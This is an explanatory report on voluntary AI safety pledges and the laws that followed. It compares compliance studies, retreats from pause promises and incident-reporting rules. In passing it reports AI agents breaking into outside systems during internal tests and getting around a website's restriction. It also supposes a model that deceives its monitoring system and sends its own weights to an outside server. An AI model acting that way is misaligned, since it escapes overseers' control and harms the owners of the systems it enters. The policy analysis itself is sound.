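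The principles on frontier AI cover dual-use risk. One describes prudence at the frontier as "common sense". Freedom Bunker reports that the text calls for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems. A passage quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says that AI developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that developers must address "potential existential risks".

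None of this specifies what Heron's makers should do about an uplift of 22 points. The foundation's stated aim was to frame values and limits, not to design a regulatory system. Thesis9 notes that no organisation checks whether companies follow the principles, but argues that campaigners and politicians will be able to quote them back at the companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the text and said that recent cyberattacks and the warnings about encryption showed that companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens.

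### How the pledges compare

| Pledge | Signatories | Subject | Dual-use risk | Outside checks required? | Halt promised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | 7 American companies | Testing, security and public trust | Names biology and hacking | Outside red-teaming, but no named auditor | No |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Safety frameworks and thresholds | Covers "severe risks" and misuse, but names no weapon | Outside red-teaming, but no check on the final decision | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the company's threshold |
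| New Delhi commitments (February 2026) | Frontier companies and Indian ones | Usage data and tests in more languages | None | No | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | 6 American companies and President Trump | Internal controls and audits | Names hacking, biology and chemistry | Yes, by an external auditor or evaluator | No |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No formal signatories | Values for developing and using AI | Names bioweapons and attacks on critical systems | No | No, but calls for international red lines |

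The Seoul commitments promise the strongest response to danger but are the vaguest about what the dangers are. A company could comply with their wording and still leave hacking out of its framework, if it did not consider hacking a severe risk. The White House texts of 2023 and 2026 name the dangers more clearly, but they do not commit a company to stop if it finds one.

All six companies behind the 2026 accord have also signed the Seoul commitments, so they could combine the two. Heron's maker could write its 20-point threshold into the controls that the external auditor examines. The auditor would then have to check whether the company had measured the uplift properly and held the model back when it should have. The company would still choose the threshold but would find the result harder to ignore. The accord does not require this arrangement, which would not cover the Chinese, Korean,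 French and Emirati companies that signed only in Seoul.

Publishing audit results would matter as much as doing the audits, because the published frameworks show rivals only what a company intends to do. Audits could show whether it has done so, but the companies have not promised to let outsiders see the results.

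## Have the companies kept their promises?

Companies have mostly kept the promises that cost little or that customers can see, and have been much less reliable about the expensive ones. This assessment is provisional because researchers have had to rely largely on the companies' own documents. The 2026 pledges are too recent to judge because the first deadlines under the September accord fall on 31 December.

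### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments in 2023 or 2024. Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two people independently scored each company on each question. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

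OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%). The average was 53.3%.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, at 92.2%. This score is somewhat inflated, since many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 83.9%, higher than the score for any other commitment.

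The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the company scores it reports fit the lower figure. The second-weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. OpenAI lost a point for not adequately reporting its model's limitations. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

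Some of the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment did not define what would be enough.

The scores also do not show that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. The original seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were a better fit for the pledges. They recommend that, six months after making a pledge, companies report what they have done to fulfil it.

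### Who published a safety framework?

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from around the deadline, lists frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories, including a draft from xAI. Nvidia published its framework later, and METR (2025) counted 12 in March.

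Nine months later the number had not changed. The eight signatories without a full framework were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. In their paper on Chinese emergency planning, Zhang and colleagues conclude that all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, failed to honour the commitment. Some lists name only six, leaving out IBM because it had summarised its existing practices and Samsung because it had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

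MiniMax and 01.AI joined in the month of the deadline, which is a fair excuse for missing it but not for publishing nothing by December. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had two years, but neither had a framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in June 2026.

The deadline does seem to have prompted companies to publish frameworks. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine more companies, all Seoul signatories, had published theirs by March 2025, but no others followed.

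A company can also publish a framework that leaves out what it promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 documents:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Some form of oversight or accountability | 12 of 12 |

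Only six frameworks contained capability thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul text allowed other kinds of threshold, so a missing capability threshold is not always a breach. A framework with no conditions for halting a release is harder to excuse, because the promise to hold back a dangerous model was the strongest part of the pledge.

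### How good are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit SaferAI graded the same 12 documents against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each document from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "may consider".

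The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The scores look very low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A fairer benchmark is what AI companies already do. A company that copied the best version of each element from its peers would score 54%.

The frameworks did best on setting out who decides whether a model may go ahead, with ten of the 12 companies scoring at least 50%. They did worst on looking for new kinds of risk, where nearly every company scored zero. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

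The Future of Life Institute uses a panel of outside experts, seven in the latest edition of its index, to grade companies on safety practices more broadly. The institute is not a neutral sponsor, because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the experts set the grades. The table compares the institute's grades for safety frameworks, including those in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), with the SaferAI scores.

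| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No framework | D- | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little, because the experts weigh the evidence as they see fit and one expert was new in 2026. The most surprising change is that Anthropic's grade rose in the period when it gave up its firm promise to pause. Reviewers still found its framework the most detailed and liked its provisions for outside review, but one thought the retreat from that promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

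### The promises that changed

By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also moved some risks from the framework to its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns.

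OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", with stronger requirements for safeguards. That description has some merit. "High" now describes what a model can do, so a company can reasonably release a model rated "High" if its safeguards work. The revised text also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches "Critical".

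The clause about rivals is harder to defend. Suppose five companies can each build a dangerous model, and each has a 90% chance of holding it back. If their promises are unconditional, the average number of releases is 0.5. If each promise lapses once any rival releases, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one company releases and frees the others to do the same. OpenAI could rightly argue that holding back a single model protects few people once the same ability is on sale elsewhere, but Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

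Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, and committed the company to pause if it fell short. The new version replaces that commitment with a weaker promise to consider pausing, which depends partly on competitors. It also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

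In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
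- Some of the safeguards it would need for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must have outside experts review the report in some circumstances. The goals and reports give outsiders more to read than before, but Anthropic describes the goals as nonbinding.

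Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step triggers a response. In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the Seoul commitments allow changes if a company explains them publicly, as Anthropic did at length. But the same commitments include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control, and Anthropic's promise to consider pausing is weaker than that.

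Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause are credible, and the third is probably right. They also show why a company's promise to pause offers less protection than it seems to. Such a promise matters most when rivals are catching up and the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic cited both conditions when it withdrew its own.

xAI's revision is more troubling because of its timing. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out, as Stelling and colleagues point out. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a threshold that disappears a month after a model crosses it is no use as a limit.

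Frequent revision makes such changes hard to follow. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Some revisions may be sensible corrections, but outsiders cannot easily tell these from weakened commitments unless the company lists and explains each change.

### Two companies that slowed down anyway

Companies have sometimes still acted cautiously under weaker promises. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that the models would behave as intended. Much of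 the work on Astra also had to wait until it met stricter security rules.

Some of these measures were expensive. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

This is the best evidence that a safety framework can affect a company's decisions. The framework already included the Critical level, and reaching it required OpenAI to have safeguards before it finished the model. But OpenAI was also reacting to the July break-in at Hugging Face by other models, which had shown that its controls were inadequate. It is impossible to tell how much the company would have slowed down without the break-in.

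Anthropic's six-week delay in November also came after it had dropped its firm pledge to pause. Both companies were therefore willing to delay for weeks, though not necessarily for months.

### When should government testers get access?

The 2023 White House commitments included sharing information with governments. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of this from only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements letting the US institute test their models directly. All 16 had joined a consortium run by the institute, but the researchers found no sign that companies used it to give the government non-public information.

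Outside testers' access is also less useful if it comes late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Testers could still warn the public in time, but not the staff already using the model. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so it may look worse than competitors that said nothing.

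The disagreement is about when a model becomes risky enough to need outside scrutiny. A company can argue that an unfinished model keeps changing, so early results may not describe the one it sells, and that giving more people access makes theft more likely. But agents have broken into outside systems during internal tests, before any public release, so scrutiny that starts only when the product is finished can come too late.

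OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's hacking ability before deploying the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This would protect customers, but a promise tied to deployment sets no deadline for giving testers access to a model that staff are already using, and under a voluntary arrangement the company decides when to give it.

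Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also criticized Google DeepMind and OpenAI for offering to pay some of their outside testers. A tester who hopes for more work has a reason to be tactful, although payment does not make a test dishonest and someone has to cover the cost. Companies also often do not say whether testers are free to publish what they find.

### Good documents and good practice

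In all these studies, a company can get credit for a well-written policy that it doesn't follow. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A study that assessed only the framework would credit xAI for the promise and miss its failure to keep it.

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and an F for its safety framework is fair because it has not published one. But the grade is not evidence that the company does no testing. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without releasing the results. It was also among 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 to assess the safety of models before making them public.

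Secrecy can be sensible, because a company that described exactly how it protects its model weights would be helping thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero for security may therefore have strong protections, while others may have none, and a score based on public disclosures cannot distinguish between them. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weight security, which shows that companies can disclose something useful without revealing much that would help thieves.

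Asking the companies directly helps only a little. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index answered its survey. Anthropic and Meta replied that they had fully implemented most of the measures in their frameworks. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

A company could also raise a score based on documents by publishing a clearer page about its existing practices, while one that spent the same money on better tests but published nothing about them would gain nothing. Publication is still worth rewarding because outsiders need something to check, but an improving score is weak evidence that the models are becoming safer.

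### Did the pledges fail?

One view is that the pledges failed because they did little to restrain the companies and gave governments a reason to wait. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories did not deliver the document they had promised, and none faced a penalty. Most of the published frameworks are vague where following them would cost money. Four leading companies then weakened the promise to pause as their models approached the levels at which it might have applied.

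On the other hand, no company had published a framework of this kind before Anthropic did in September 2023, and 12 had by March 2025. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to develop better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on the same idea. The frameworks also made criticism easier. Because Anthropic had put its promise to pause in writing, critics could show that it later weakened that promise.

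Anthropic is judging its own policy and might have built the filters anyway. Companies also have commercial reasons to test their models. But the sudden rise from three frameworks to 12 around the Paris deadline is hard to explain without the pledge, and some of the companies, such as Naver and G42, were under much less public scrutiny than OpenAI.

The case that the companies have kept their promises is the stronger one on documents and routine testing, but the weaker one on restraint. Publishing a safety framework was closer to a stag hunt, in which each company does best by cooperating if the others do, and a promise and a deadline were enough for most companies. Pausing development was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing whatever its rivals do, and by 2026 Anthropic was openly citing its rivals as a reason not to promise a pause.

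## Which safety duties are now law, and what does legal force change?

A company that keeps a voluntary promise can fall behind a rival that breaks it. A law can reduce that disadvantage by imposing the same duty and penalty on both. The first legal duties designed for the most capable models have been taking effect since August 2025 in the European Union, California and South Korea. Those in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. These duties cover much of what companies had already promised, such as having a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. But the American laws leave out the promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous.

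### How each law decides which models it covers

All five laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations (a presumption) | None | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
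| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the main duties | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the main duties | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the main duties | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
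| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, with other conditions | None for the safety duties | January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would pass the European threshold after about three days and the American one after 29.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the provider can argue that its model is less capable. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

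In the American states, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The same definition appears almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

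The states put their heaviest duties on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer that trains an equally powerful model must still report critical incidents and publish a basic description of the model, but the penalty clauses for these duties apply only to large developers.

### The European Union: a law with a voluntary code

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harm to fundamental rights, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

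These duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that describes one way of meeting them. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

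Suppose the maker of Heron, the invented model used earlier to explain the Seoul pledge, signs the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part, describes what the company must do:

1. Notify the Commission that Heron has passed the compute line or will pass it.
2. Confirm a safety framework no later than four weeks after that notice and two weeks before release. The framework has to define tiers of risk, justify which risks are acceptable, and estimate when the company will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now.
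3. Run quick tests throughout development, at points the company has set in advance.
4. Carry out a full risk assessment before release. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. Report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The company still sets Heron's limit of 20 percentage points of uplift, as it did under the Seoul pledge, but officials can now see how it chose the limit and have the power to object. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The Act also lets the Commission restrict the sale of a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which is the closest any of these five laws comes to an enforceable halt.

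The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories must publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral signed the code but had no public framework in June 2026, so it may have given officials a document that outside graders could not see.

It is too early to judge enforcement. In the first year the European Commission could not impose fines, and the AI Office held technical meetings with providers instead. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are following it. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. When the amendment was still a proposal, Lawfare's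 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that this delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

### Three American states

The state laws concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Information available in a similar form elsewhere doesn't count, so the definition includes a rough version of uplift.

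In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This reporting is especially useful because several of the 2026 break-ins happened during companies' own tests. The law also protects employees who report dangers and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

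California's law makes a company's safety promises enforceable but sets no minimum for them. Suppose Heron's maker has promised in its framework not to release a model with an uplift above 20 points, and then releases Heron at 22. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. But if the company first raises its limit to 30, it only has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

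New York's requirements are similar, but its law creates a specialist office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing an ownership statement and paying a share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the law does not let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

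Illinois went further and became the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor every year, give it unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These conditions are stronger than those in the White House accord of September 2026, which does not require publication. But Illinois auditors, like the accord's, check each company only against its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

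### South Korea, China and the Council of Europe

South Korea's law requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for handling safety incidents. A decree sets the compute threshold, and the government can change a decree more easily than a statute. Korean officials promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The maximum fine is so low that an order to correct a problem would matter more to a large company.

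China regulates AI mostly through rules for services offered to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make providers responsible for illegal content, and require a security assessment and a filing with regulators for services that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules are binding and cover many more companies than the American laws do, but they focus on the content a service produces. They do not set a compute threshold above which developers must test whether a model could help with weapons.

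The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess and reduce risks to them. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to control those companies by other measures. The convention excludes national defence. A government could comply without setting any threshold for frontier models.

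### An incident on 1 March 2027

Suppose Heron's maker is a large developer that sells in all these places. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that a copy of Heron in ordinary internal use has deceived the monitoring system and sent its own weights to an outside server. They conclude that this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

This is a "critical safety incident" under the three state laws because the model deceived its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Under the EU code, it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline according to the law firm BCLP.

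| Report goes to | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York's new office | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU AI Office | 5 days | Saturday 6 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

If staff found that the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states would require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU code sets a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

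The start of a reporting period can matter as much as its length. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, and a company might argue that until its investigation was complete, it had discovered only some odd records. New York's period begins when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the records already supported that belief on 22 February, the New York deadline would have passed on 25 February, four days before the company's official discovery. The EU code counts from the day the company becomes aware, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains.

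OpenAI waited 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, longer than any of these deadlines. But the state laws probably would not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got around a website's restriction but, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, did not deceive OpenAI itself. The five-day category in the EU code fits the intrusion better, but Latham & Watkins, another law firm, complains that the code leaves the criteria for reporting incidents unclear.

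A report might not have reached Australia either. None of the state laws requires a developer to tell the victim, and all three exempt the reports from public-records requests. California and Illinois allow officials to pass a report to their own state's authorities or the federal government. New York's office may, but need not, share one with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign agency. The laws therefore give some governments better information but don't close the information gap between governments that the Medicare case exposed.

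### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 16 companies promised in Seoul the following May to write their own. Later that year, California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. It would have required extensive testing and a way to shut models down, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a group of experts to design an alternative (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

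The resulting law, SB 53, states that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. New York's lawmakers repeated this reasoning almost word for word. The first commitment in the EU code is also to adopt a framework.

The idea gained legal force, but American lawmakers dropped its most restrictive part, the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but doesn't require it to withhold a dangerous one. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. It also would have required yearly independent reviews. The final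 law contains neither provision.

Developers can still change their safety commitments under SB 53, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its promise to pause. The law had been in force for nearly two months. It required Anthropic to publish the change and a justification, which the company did, but it could not force the company to keep the old promise.

Enforcing whatever a company writes may also encourage it to commit to less. A court can test a promise such as "We will not release a model above 20 points", while "we may consider delaying release" is almost impossible to break. A careful company could therefore face more legal risk than one with a vague framework. New York tries to limit this problem by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and the EU code requires them to justify the risks they accept.

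### What legal force adds

The clearest gain is that large developers must now publish basic safety documents. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A large developer that released a frontier model today without publishing its risk assessments would break California law. The eight Seoul signatories that never published a full framework faced no penalty, but the American laws would apply only to those with enough revenue and a large enough model.

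A law also makes the documents more credible. Outside graders have had to assume that company reports are truthful, but a large developer can now be penalized for misleading the public, and the law protects employees who report such deception. California lets companies redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

Legal duties also keep competitors from saving money by doing less, because every large developer whose frontier models operate in New York must meet the same requirements, wherever its head office is. This protection is only partial, because a court may struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no American assets, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

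The penalties vary widely. The EU could fine a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, or about €192 million a week, up to €300 million. If rushing a model out one week early earned the company an extra week's sales, the highest fine would make this unprofitable only if the chance of being caught exceeded 64%. In the American states, a $1 million penalty is less than an hour's sales for a company of that size. New York's lawmakers originally set maximums of $10 million and $30 million before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, according to Andrews of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may deter large companies more than the state penalties do.

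### Ageing numbers, costs and inexperienced regulators

The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wrote it for about five to 15 providers, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they take only about 20 months to go from that threshold to the American one. Regulators could then spend much of their time on models well behind the frontier.

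A fixed compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a model matching one that had needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only about 2 × 10²⁵ and would fall outside the American definition. Raising the threshold would miss more dangerous models and lowering it would catch more harmless ones, so compute works best as a first filter, followed by tests of what a model can do. The EU can do this because its threshold is only a presumption. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

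Definitions of harm can become outdated too. All three states defined "critical incident" before OpenAI and the UK institute revealed their agents' break-ins in the summer of 2026. New York's office could respond with new reporting rules. Critics worried about the office's broad powers even before the final amendments, as the title of Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* suggests. But without such powers, regulators would have to wait for a legislature to act each time the technology changes.

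Industry groups also object to the cost. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Stateline that California's bill was "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and lacked measurable standards. The second complaint is partly true. Lawmakers let companies set their own thresholds because nobody had agreed on better ones, so two companies can both comply while accepting very different risks.

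The first complaint is weaker for the companies these laws cover. California accepts an ordinary system card as the required report, and the largest developers already publish one. Even a $5 million audit would cost at most 1% of revenue for any company that Illinois requires to have one. The cost could matter more in Europe, which has no revenue exemption for models with systemic risk, though its code allows simpler procedures for small companies.

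Weak expertise is a more serious problem, since a regulator that can't judge a developer's tests may approve poor ones or demand pointless ones. The EU drafters wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, and urged the Commission to offer higher pay and hire faster, as the UK institute had. A later report by the organisation Pour Demain, described in Lawfare, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has since expanded its staff. In California and Illinois, reports go to emergency agencies that have far more experience with natural disasters than with machine learning.

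Supporters of the American approach answer that a government has to start somewhere. Brookings describes California's law as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. This responds to the "evidence dilemma", but it works only if someone with enough expertise reads the reports and the law's definitions cover the incidents that matter.

### Washington against the states

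A December 2025 executive order tries to limit state AI laws by threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money, according to Andrews and Government Technology. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it (preemption). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to restrict state AI laws for several years.

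The best argument for preemption is that companies should not need 50 different safety programmes for one model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), described the state laws as an "emerging patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), concluded that the three states had effectively created a national standard. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could avoid them.

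For frontier models, the second description is more accurate so far. The three laws have nearly identical definitions and framework duties, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in each. The remaining burden is mostly duplicate paperwork, plus the Illinois audit. That could change if more states pass laws with different definitions.

State lawmakers have also prepared for a federal standard. California and New York can let developers follow equivalent federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's. Illinois offers a similar exemption from its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

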